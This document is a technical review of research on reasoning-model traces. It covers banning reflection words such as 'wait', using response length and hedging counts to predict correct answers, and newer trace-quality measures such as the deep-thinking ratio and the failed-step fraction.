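Ghosal and colleagues also tried dividing the tokens among several independent traces and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, the smallest model scored about 10 points above its normal accuracy with this method and about 12 points below it with a single forced trace. Part of the advantage comes from voting, which a single trace can't use, but the total number of tokens clearly doesn't determine how much they help.

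### NoWait: banning reflection words

If reflection words are necessary for good reasoning, banning them should reduce accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* with a method called NoWait. They took frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 and settled on a list of 17, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "check" and "verify". For each model, they found every token that contained a listed word, removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" (for "oh") by hand, and made the remaining tokens almost impossible to sample. The list also includes "now", "other" and "any", so the ban affects much ordinary writing.

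Wang and colleagues tested five model series (QwQ, Phi-4, Qwen3, Kimi-VL and QvQ) on ten benchmarks of text, images and video. They summarise the reduction in trace length as up to 27–51%, while individual results ranged from about 4% to 60%. On text benchmarks, accuracy before and after the ban was as follows. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems, easier than AIME:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
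|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 69.2 → 63.1 |
| **Fine-tuned on traces** | | | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 59.6 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 57.1 → 51.7 |
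| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 53.5 → 76.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | 54.1 → 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 49.1 → 40.9 |

On AIME 2025, the models fine-tuned on traces lost 9 to 17 points, while those trained with reinforcement learning gained or lost no more than about 3. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, and that removing the key words in that structure disrupts their reasoning.

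The groups are not cleanly separated, because QwQ-32B was also fine-tuned before its reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned models are mostly smaller. Some scores are also odd. Qwen3-14B starts 11 points above Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025 and ends 3 points below it, so an unusually high starting score may exaggerate its loss. Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, which puts it well ahead of the 32-billion-parameter model, looks more like a marking problem than an effect of the ban.

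Accuracy often fell on image benchmarks. Kimi-VL's dropped by an average of 3.4 points across four benchmarks, while its traces became about half as long. Its largest drop was from 34.8% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini, a set of problems that combine images and text. QvQ lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points on the same four benchmarks. On two video benchmarks, QvQ's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on one and did not change on the other.

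Banning words does not necessarily stop a model from checking its work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and verified its result without the banned words. It did so once, whereas the original trace went through essentially the same algebra five times.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, likewise found little loss of accuracy on MATH-500 when they penalised eight words, including "wait", "hmm" and "but", which shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports a contrary result on maths benchmarks: accuracy fell substantially when models were banned from using words they tend to write when their internal state is most informative about the correct answer. Banning an equal number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. The random ban is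 a useful control, but it may have disrupted the models less, because banning a token that a model rarely uses barely changes its output.

### Banning the words only when the answer looks settled

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, made the ban depend on how certain the model was of its answer. At each paragraph break, their program asks for a provisional final answer on the side, without adding it to the trace. It then calculates a certainty score and a probability of banning reflection words:

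C = 1 − (average entropy of the answer's tokens) / log(vocabulary size)

p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

At a score of 0.9 or lower, the model can write any word. At 0.95, the program blocks "wait", "but", "alternatively", "hmm" and their variants half the time, and at 1 it always blocks them. A score of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it corresponds to about three equally likely tokens at each position in the answer.

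The most informative test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC 2023:

| Probability of banning | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 0.25 | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Depends on certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

The 50% ban and the certainty-based ban blocked the same words and produced responses of similar length, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 points. Length can't explain that gap, so the timing of the ban seems to matter. But the gap is only 10 correct answers out of 120 (40 problems, three runs each). The full ban lowered accuracy by 10.8 points here but by only 1 point when Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same competition. In their test, the starting accuracy was lower and the ban shortened responses by only 10%.

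Across seven models and four benchmarks, the certainty-based ban shortened responses by 18.5–41.9% and changed average accuracy by between −3.0 and +3.0 points. Huang, Lin and colleagues report the largest loss for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 82.2% to 79.2%. Most of this loss came from GPQA-Diamond, where the model dropped from 71.4% to 64.0%. NoWait lowered the same model's score on that benchmark by 6 points, so even a model trained with reinforcement learning may need reflection words for some kinds of question, or its certainty may be a poor basis for banning them there.

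*Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new consideration or an alternative. After it, the model mostly double-checks or restates what it already has. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that "Wait" tends to have a low probability when it introduces a reflection that only confirms earlier work. Blocking the word only when its probability was below about 0.3 removed many of these confirmations and left most other reflections in place.

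A "wait" can therefore prompt useful work while the answer is still open, but a count treats it the same as one that comes after the answer is settled. One "wait" can also lead to more. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into a trace, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Conversely, the learned token triggered useful reconsideration without adding a "wait" to the count, and in Kou and colleagues' GRPO run, the word disappeared while accuracy nearly doubled.

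## Length and hedging words as predictors of a correct answer

The number of words such as "wait" in an answer might help predict whether it is correct, even if writing them does little to make it so. Response length might also help, and both are easy to measure once a model has answered. Althoubi tested the two signals in September 2026. Shorter answers to maths problems were correct much more often, and counting hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" seemed to add no predictive value beyond length.

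### Thinking on and off in the same model

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a setting. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both ways to compare each model with itself. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so differences between them can't come from model size or training data. The study also included two Olmo-3-Think models, which always write a trace, and two Gemma-3 models, which don't write one. That makes eight models if each Qwen3 mode is counted separately.

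Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses across all models. On MATH-500, AIME and AMC, the model writes its own answer. On GPQA-Diamond it chooses from four options, and on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, it chooses from ten. A program compared each final answer with the known correct answer. This suits a study of length, because a grader that favoured short responses would make brevity look like a sign of correctness.

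On MATH-500, brevity had the following AUROC (the chance that a random correct answer is shorter than a random wrong one):

| Model | Reasoning trace | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.838 |

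Althoubi predicted a stronger signal with reasoning but counted the prediction as failed because the signal averaged 0.872 with a trace and 0.878 without. Within each Qwen3 pair, the signal was slightly stronger with thinking on, by 0.030 and 0.011, but differences that small may be noise.

These figures pool all 500 problems, so they include the effect of difficulty. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 95.7% of its 4,000 responses right and about 170 wrong. At least half of the wrong responses came from about 17 problems that the model usually failed. The AUROC of 0.868 therefore depends heavily on whether the model writes more on a few hard problems, and is weak evidence about which of its eight answers to one problem to trust.

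Althoubi separately compared plain majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers, with weighted voting, which can count shorter or less hedged answers more heavily. Across seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, no combination significantly beat plain majority voting. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so even a good signal had little opportunity to improve the result.

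### Other benchmarks and answer formats

When Althoubi pooled the other four benchmarks, the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower than on MATH-500, depending on the model. The drop was largest for Gemma-3-27B, which had the highest AUROC on MATH-500. Question format seems to account for much of the decline. Across models, the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended maths benchmarks, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. The 0.965 came from AMC, so length can predict correctness very well outside MATH-500.

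Guessing weakens any signal on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *K* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right. Its accuracy *a* is K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Nothing in a response separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which limits the AUROC to

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-3-12B was right 38.6% of the time when it picked a valid option. With four options, this makes *K* about 18%, so more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses and the limit is 0.735. But on MMLU-Pro the limit is at least 0.98 for all eight models, so guessing can't explain a weak length signal there. Althoubi's other explanation for a weak signal is that response length varies less on multiple-choice questions.

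Truncation may have made length a better predictor of correctness on the hardest maths problems. With thinking on, 9.2% of Qwen3-8B's AIME responses hit the 32,768-token limit, compared with 0.6% on MATH-500. Since 27.8% of its AIME responses were wrong, truncated responses could make up to a third of the wrong ones.

On at least one task, preferring shorter responses would slightly favour worse ones. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models extracted cause-and-effect links from documents, and most scored slightly higher with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which rewards finding true links and penalises false ones, rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. The correlations were weak, below 0.2, and were statistically significant for only two models.

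### Removing length from the hedging count

Long responses contain more words of every kind, including hedging words. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, the hedging count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, with fewer hedging words indicating a correct answer. After Althoubi regressed out response length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. The calculation uses ranks:

1. Rank all responses by length and, separately, by their number of hedging words.
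2. Fit a straight line that predicts the hedging rank from the length rank.
3. Subtract the predicted rank from the actual one. The result, called the residual, is positive if a response hedges more than is usual for its length.
4. Calculate the AUROC again, using the residual in place of the count.

In this invented example, the two rankings are similar, and the line has a slope of 0.89:

| Response | Tokens | Hedging words | Hedging rank | Predicted rank | Residual | Correct? |
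|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4 | 2 | 1.29 | +0.71 | Yes |
| B | 1,400 | 2 | 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 | Yes |
| C | 2,600 | 7 | 3 | 3.06 | −0.06 | No |
| D | 3,500 | 11 | 4 | 3.94 | +0.06 | Yes |
| E | 6,000 | 30 | 6 | 4.83 | +1.17 | No |
| F | 9,000 | 24 | 5 | 5.71 | −0.71 | No |

The correct answer has fewer hedging words than the incorrect one in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. After correcting for length, it has the lower residual in only five pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. Because the correction uses ranks, it can account for hedging that grows faster or slower than length, which a straight line through the raw counts could not. It also removes more of the signal than dividing by length, which left an AUROC of 0.611.

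Althoubi found that, for this model on this benchmark, the hedging count did not help predict correctness beyond what length did. This is a narrower claim than Althoubi's conclusion that hedging counts are "length wearing a semantic costume". A "wait" often starts a recheck, which adds tokens. If doubt lengthens responses in this way, regressing out length also removes information that came from the doubt. Regressing the hedging count out of length would show whether length helps predict correctness beyond what hedging does.

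The method also fits one line to all problems. If hedging accompanied errors on easy problems but reflected useful caution on hard ones, the two effects could cancel out.

A count with many zeros causes a different problem, which may explain why the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B's hedging count fell from 0.467 before the correction to 0.148 after it. If most of Gemma's responses contain no hedging words, the fitted line still predicts slightly more hedging in longer responses, so among responses with none, the longest have the lowest residuals and appear the most confident. The residual then mostly measures length, in the wrong direction. Brevity had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so ranking responses from longest to shortest would score 0.107, which is close to 0.148. The corrected figure therefore may not mean that, for a given length, heavy hedging is a strong sign of a correct answer.

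As further support, Althoubi cites a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, in which hedging had a weight near zero for most models. But for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, length also had a weight near zero (−0.015, compared with −0.029 for hedging). The formula relied mainly on how often the eight answers agreed, so the low weight for hedging doesn't show that length had replaced it.

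In Wang's analysis of visual puzzles, wrong answers contained 0.435 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than correct ones (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69), after controlling for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. On a second task the estimate was larger but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Explicit self-corrections did not differ clearly between correct and wrong answers on either task. Whether hedging words help predict correctness beyond length may therefore depend on the task.

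### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

Almost a year before Althoubi's study, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, had credited reasoning training with making length informative. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with four reasoning models from the same family. The models answered questions from ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Three different prompts also asked them to state their confidence: as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or by listing their five best guesses with a confidence for each. The average AUROC of brevity was:

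| Model | Reasoning training | Phrase | Number | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.631 |
| iw-SFT | Fine-tuning on traces | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| OpenThinker2 | Fine-tuning on traces | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.754 |
| R1-Distill | Fine-tuning on traces | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Skywork-OR1 | GRPO applied to R1-Distill | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.714 |

Length predicted a correct answer better in every reasoning model than in the chat model. Most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning on traces, and the reinforcement learning that turned R1-Distill into Skywork-OR1 added another 3 to 6 points.

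Truncation could explain part of the increase. The researchers limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which reasoning models reach far more easily than chat models, and a truncated response is long and likely to be wrong. Truncation is unlikely to explain the whole signal, because *U-Space* excluded truncated responses from three newer reasoning models and still measured an average AUROC of 0.686 for length on four benchmarks.

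Devic and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's length bias explains why response length predicts correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by response length. The average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. Length can evidently become more predictive without the bias, although it was still not very informative after either of these short training runs.

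Devic and colleagues emphasise "forking" tokens, at which the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. In the two reasoning models they examined, the number of these tokens in a trace closely tracked its length, with a typical rank correlation above 0.8. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length in the same test. Counting only the best single token for each dataset gave 0.724. That token was "maybe" on seven datasets and never "wait". The single-token figure is biased upward because the researchers picked each token after seeing how well it predicted correct answers. Althoubi's regression suggests that much of the predictive power of these counts comes from length, but Devic and colleagues did not control for length.

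Althoubi found no advantage for reasoning models on MATH-500 and attributes the disagreement to answer format, arguing that multiple-choice questions allow little variation in length, whereas solutions to competition problems vary greatly. But TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two of Devic and colleagues' ten datasets, have free-response questions and show the same jump. With the phrase prompt, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.608 for the chat model and 0.751 to 0.851 for the reasoning models. On NonambigQA, the corresponding values were 0.513 and 0.678 to 0.745.

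It may matter more whether a task leads an ordinary model to write out working of varying length. Maths problems do, but trivia questions usually don't unless the prompt asks for more. When the prompt asked for five guesses, the chat model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.608 to 0.759, higher than R1-Distill's 0.723 with the same prompt. Reasoning training may have a similar effect by making models write out their working on every kind of question.

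Neither study isolates the effect of training on maths. Switching off Qwen3's thinking does not undo its reasoning training, so Althoubi's case depends on the two Gemma models. Althoubi says they had no reasoning training of any kind, but Google rewarded correct maths answers when training Gemma 3. A more direct test would measure response length on MATH-500 for Devic and colleagues' chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

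### Several answers to the same problem

Devic and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by sorting 10,000 maths questions into difficulty levels assigned by GPT-4o. Length still predicted correctness within each level. However, questions at the same level can vary considerably in difficulty, and each question received only one response.

*Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AMC 2023 and from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, on AIME 2025. For both models, longer responses were less accurate, across the whole benchmark and within the individual problems the paper plotted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, so its result also supports Althoubi's view that length can be informative without reasoning training. *ShorterBetter* had already found that longer responses were less accurate, using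 ten responses per problem from two models fine-tuned on traces.

The researchers read responses of different lengths to the same problem and concluded that the long ones usually contained an early mistake, such as a wrong approach. To test this, they cut incorrect responses off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% already gave much lower accuracy than starting over. A bad start can therefore make a response both longer and less likely to be right, even if the extra length itself does no harm. Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction, the share of a trace that belongs to abandoned attempts, is meant to measure such failures more directly.

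In *To Think or Not to Think*, length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model could sometimes solve. Very short responses to those questions were also less accurate, so always picking the shortest response would sometimes mean picking one that had stopped too early.

The same study then trained models with rewards that depended on response length. The short reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the response's length as a share of the maximum. The long reward added that share instead. With the short reward, Qwen3-1.7B's responses got shorter, and its accuracy improved on many questions it had previously solved 25–50% of the time. But the reward also encouraged correct answers, so accuracy might have improved without the length penalty.

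Training Qwen3-4B with the short reward made its responses shorter at first, but they later grew again, mainly because of longer wrong answers. The researchers suspect that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to finish valid solutions. With the long reward, later increases in length coincided with more repetition. In both cases, the extra length late in training came largely from text that did not help.

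### The longest traces

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for a similar curve without separating the problems. They sampled three responses from each of four models to 150 MATH-500 problems, sorted each model's responses by length and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy in each group was:

| Group | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-7B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
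|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 71.1% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 84.4% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| 7 | 84.4% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 62.2% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4% | 24.4% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

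Accuracy dropped sharply in the longest traces of DeepSeek-R1 and the small model fine-tuned on R1's traces. Zhai and colleagues call the relationship weak for QwQ and essentially flat for Qwen3. They suggest that an unusually long trace signals difficulty in the first two models but is ordinary style in the other two. Qwen3's accuracy did vary, though, falling from 100% in the second length group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering. Each group has only 45 responses, so differences of several points can arise by chance.

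Truncation could also explain the collapse. Zhai and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's group of longest responses averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text usually takes considerably more tokens than words, so many of those responses may have hit the limit. Qwen3's group of longest responses averaged 8,898 words, which should not fit within 8,192 tokens. The limit therefore seems not to have applied to Qwen3's traces in the same way, which could explain why its longest responses did so much better.

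Some answers may also have been marked incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 80% overall, and no higher on its shortest responses, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version of the model on MATH-500.

### Mazes outside the training distribution

Using length as a signal of difficulty assumes that models write more when a problem needs more work. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes, for which they could calculate the necessary work exactly. They ran A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest path by exploring the most promising squares first, on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares and recorded every step in a trace. They then trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out the trace, followed by the path. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of its correct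 A* trace.

All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes from other generators, trace length was only loosely related to the number of A* steps. For one generator, which imitates the mazes of the earlier Searchformer project, there was no relationship.

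The researchers also removed all the walls, so that the model only had to cross an open grid. It found a valid path in just 5 of 100 cases, and some traces ran to the 32,000-token limit without producing one. A reader who took length as a measure of difficulty would have thought these were some of the hardest problems in the study.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs. The experiment doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from failure, because the model solved almost none of the open grids and may have produced long traces simply because it was failing. The model was also small and trained only to imitate A*, whereas large reasoning models are trained on far more varied problems, and many also undergo reinforcement learning.

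If the result also holds for such models, length could still predict errors on unfamiliar problems, because the model would write more and fail more often on them. But length would be a poor measure of how hard those problems are.

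## Measures proposed in place of length and word counts

Length and word counts ignore what the text in a trace accomplishes. Three newer measures try to capture this, using either the model's internal computation or the way the steps of a trace depend on each other:

| Measure | What it captures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | Share of tokens whose prediction stabilises only in the model's last layers | The model's internal states |
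| Failed-step fraction | Share of reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts | A language model to map each trace |
| Reasoning-flow efficiency | How strongly the reasoning concentrates on a few claims | Two language models and the puzzle's solution |

All three measures take far more work than counting tokens, so they are worth using only if they outperform length in some way. Althoubi's results on MATH-500 showed that length is a strong baseline, but problem difficulty explains part of its success, so a fair comparison uses answers to the same problem.

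### The deep-thinking ratio

A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction of the next token. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the same conversion to every earlier layer's output, which gives a provisional prediction at each layer. The early layers' predictions often already match the last layer's for a word like "and", but the prediction for the result of a sum may keep changing until close to the last layer.

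The researchers measured how far the prediction at layer *l* is from the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

D_l = H((p_L + p_l) / 2) − ½ · H(p_L) − ½ · H(p_l)

Here p_l is the probability distribution over tokens at layer *l*, p_L is the distribution at the last layer, and *H* is entropy. A token counts as deep-thinking if *D* first falls to 0.5 or less at or after 85% of the model's depth, which means layer 31 or later in a model with 36 layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in the response that meet this condition. If *D* first falls to 0.5 or less at layers 8, 12, 33, 20 and 35 for the five tokens of a response, two of them are deep-thinking and the ratio is 40%.

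Under this rule, a prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 10 and then moves away again still counts as stable from layer 10. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, instead required the distance to stay below the threshold. They consider the ratio too indiscriminate to use alone because it flags so many tokens. In three models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, 63–94% of the tokens that were unusually informative about the correct answer were deep, but these made up only 1–10% of all deep tokens.

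Chen and colleagues compared the deep-thinking ratio with length using 25 responses per question from eight model variants on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by each measure and correlated the measure with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for length, so treating shorter responses as better would give a correlation of +0.594.

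Most of that advantage comes from one variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting, whose longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Across the other seven variants, brevity averages 0.75 and the deep-thinking ratio 0.68. Chen and colleagues object that the preference for short responses was chosen after seeing the data, whereas they expect a higher ratio to be better everywhere. But in their results, higher ratios went with lower accuracy in two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and shorter responses did in three.

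These correlations pool different questions, so a question's difficulty can affect both measures. Correlations across five group averages are also weak evidence about individual answers. The results also depend on how the researchers measure distance. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative.

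### Choosing among 48 responses

Chen and colleagues also tested the ratio within problems. They sampled 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took the most common answer. Averaged over the four benchmarks, accuracy was:

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average single response | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Vote among the longest half | 80.0% | 72.9% |
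| Vote among the shortest half | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Vote among all 48 | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Vote among the half with the highest ratios | 85.7% | 79.9% |

Here the ratio beats length on the same problems by 4.2 and 2.0 points, but it beats an ordinary vote by only 0.9 and 2.1 points. The method uses about half as many tokens as the full vote, but a vote among a random half of the responses would too.

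The researchers also tried calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response and stopping the rejected responses there. On AIME 2025, this worked as well as using the whole response (94.7% versus 94.0%). They print two responses to an AIME problem, and the first 50 tokens of these mostly restate the problem, so the ratio is unlikely to be measuring effort spent on the hard steps.

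The ratio also depends on length, because its denominator is the total number of tokens in the response. Of the two printed responses, the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times as many as the right one, which contains about 710.

For the same reason, the ratio is a poor way to compare models or settings. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level made its responses longer and more accurate but lowered the ratio, and Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the ratio across models or modes. Length can also affect other internal measures. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examined how directly a model's internal states move during a trace. On programming problems, the median correlation between directness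 and difficulty changed from −0.73 to +0.41 after correction for length.

### The failed-step fraction

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and rechecking predict errors mainly because both increase when a model pursues approaches that don't work. To measure how much of a trace belongs to such approaches, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph. Each node is a reasoning step, and an arrow connects two steps if the second uses information from the first. Claude also marked each step as successful or as part of a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that belong to failed attempts.

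Suppose a model spends 5 steps on a substitution, abandons it, and then solves the problem in another 15 steps by factoring. The fraction of abandoned steps is 5/20, or 25%. If the model had instead followed the substitution to a wrong answer, the fraction would be 0, because the measure counts abandoned steps rather than incorrect ones.

The researchers calculated the failed-step fraction for ten models on 300 competition maths questions from the HARP dataset and on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. They compared it with the length of each trace and the share spent on review, meaning text that checks or restates earlier work without advancing the solution. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled the review passages. After the researchers subtracted each question's average, a lower failed-step fraction was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models on both datasets. Shorter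 length and less review were also associated with higher accuracy in most models, but Claude 3.7 was more accurate on maths when it reviewed more.

The failed-step fraction was also the best of the three measures for choosing an answer. For each problem, Feng and colleagues selected one of 64 responses by lowest fraction, shortest length, or least review (most review for Claude). On AIME 2025, selecting by lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random pick, generally more than selecting by length or review. This shows that the fraction predicts correctness on the same problem better than length does. Feng and colleagues also call it causal evidence, but selecting among finished responses doesn't change them, so the result doesn't show that dead ends cause errors. The comparison also omits majority voting, which raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points on average in Chen and colleagues'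 data.

In a repeat of the selection test on 180 HARP questions, choosing the shortest response or the one with the least review reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to 0. Feng and colleagues suspect that these questions were in Qwen's training data, but memorisation seems unlikely to make every selected answer wrong. Empty or broken traces would be a simpler explanation, since they are short and contain no review.

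Claude might also colour a step pink because it recognises a mistake, which would make the fraction partly a judgement of correctness. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain the results, because Claude didn't see the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models on AIME 2025. They also observed wrong traces in which Claude marked every step as successful.

### Removing a failed branch

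A second experiment did change the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 incorrect HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, and cut each one off just after a failed branch. They then had the model continue eight times from three versions: one with the branch, one without it, and one with a short summary in its place. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was:

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
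|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that a failed attempt still influences a model after the model backtracks. The summaries support this in three of the four rows, because they mention the failed attempt but recover most of the gain.

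All of these traces ended in a wrong answer, which makes the result harder to interpret. Continuing from an earlier point in a failed trace may help simply because it discards text that was leading to the wrong answer. *Re²* found a similar advantage in starting over. Removing an equally long stretch of successful steps would have been a useful control, as would editing traces that ended correctly. The experiment also compares keeping a dead end with erasing it, but a model partway through a trace can only abandon a dead end or continue along it. Abandoning it may still be the better choice, even though it raises the failed-step fraction.

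### Reasoning-flow efficiency

A trace can reach the right answer without abandoning anything and still include many claims that contribute little. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish such traces from focused ones. They used logic puzzles because a program can check many of the intermediate claims. Their structural analysis covers Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees so that each row and column contains the required number of tents.

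GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from a trace, and the smaller GPT-5-mini linked each claim to the earlier ones it follows from. To measure focus, the researchers send one unit of flow through this graph. It starts out divided equally among the claims that rest on no earlier claim, and each claim passes its flow on in equal parts to the claims that build on it. If q_v is the share of the total flow that passes through claim *v*, the entropy and the efficiency are

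H = −Σ_v q_v · log q_v

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C\*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C\*| is the smallest number of claims that states the full solution. Suppose a trace makes 100 claims about a puzzle whose solution takes 5 to state. If the flow is equal everywhere, *H* is log 100 and the efficiency is 0. If it is as concentrated as an equal flow through 20 claims, the efficiency is log 5 / log 20, or 0.54. If it is as concentrated as an equal flow through 5, the efficiency is 1.

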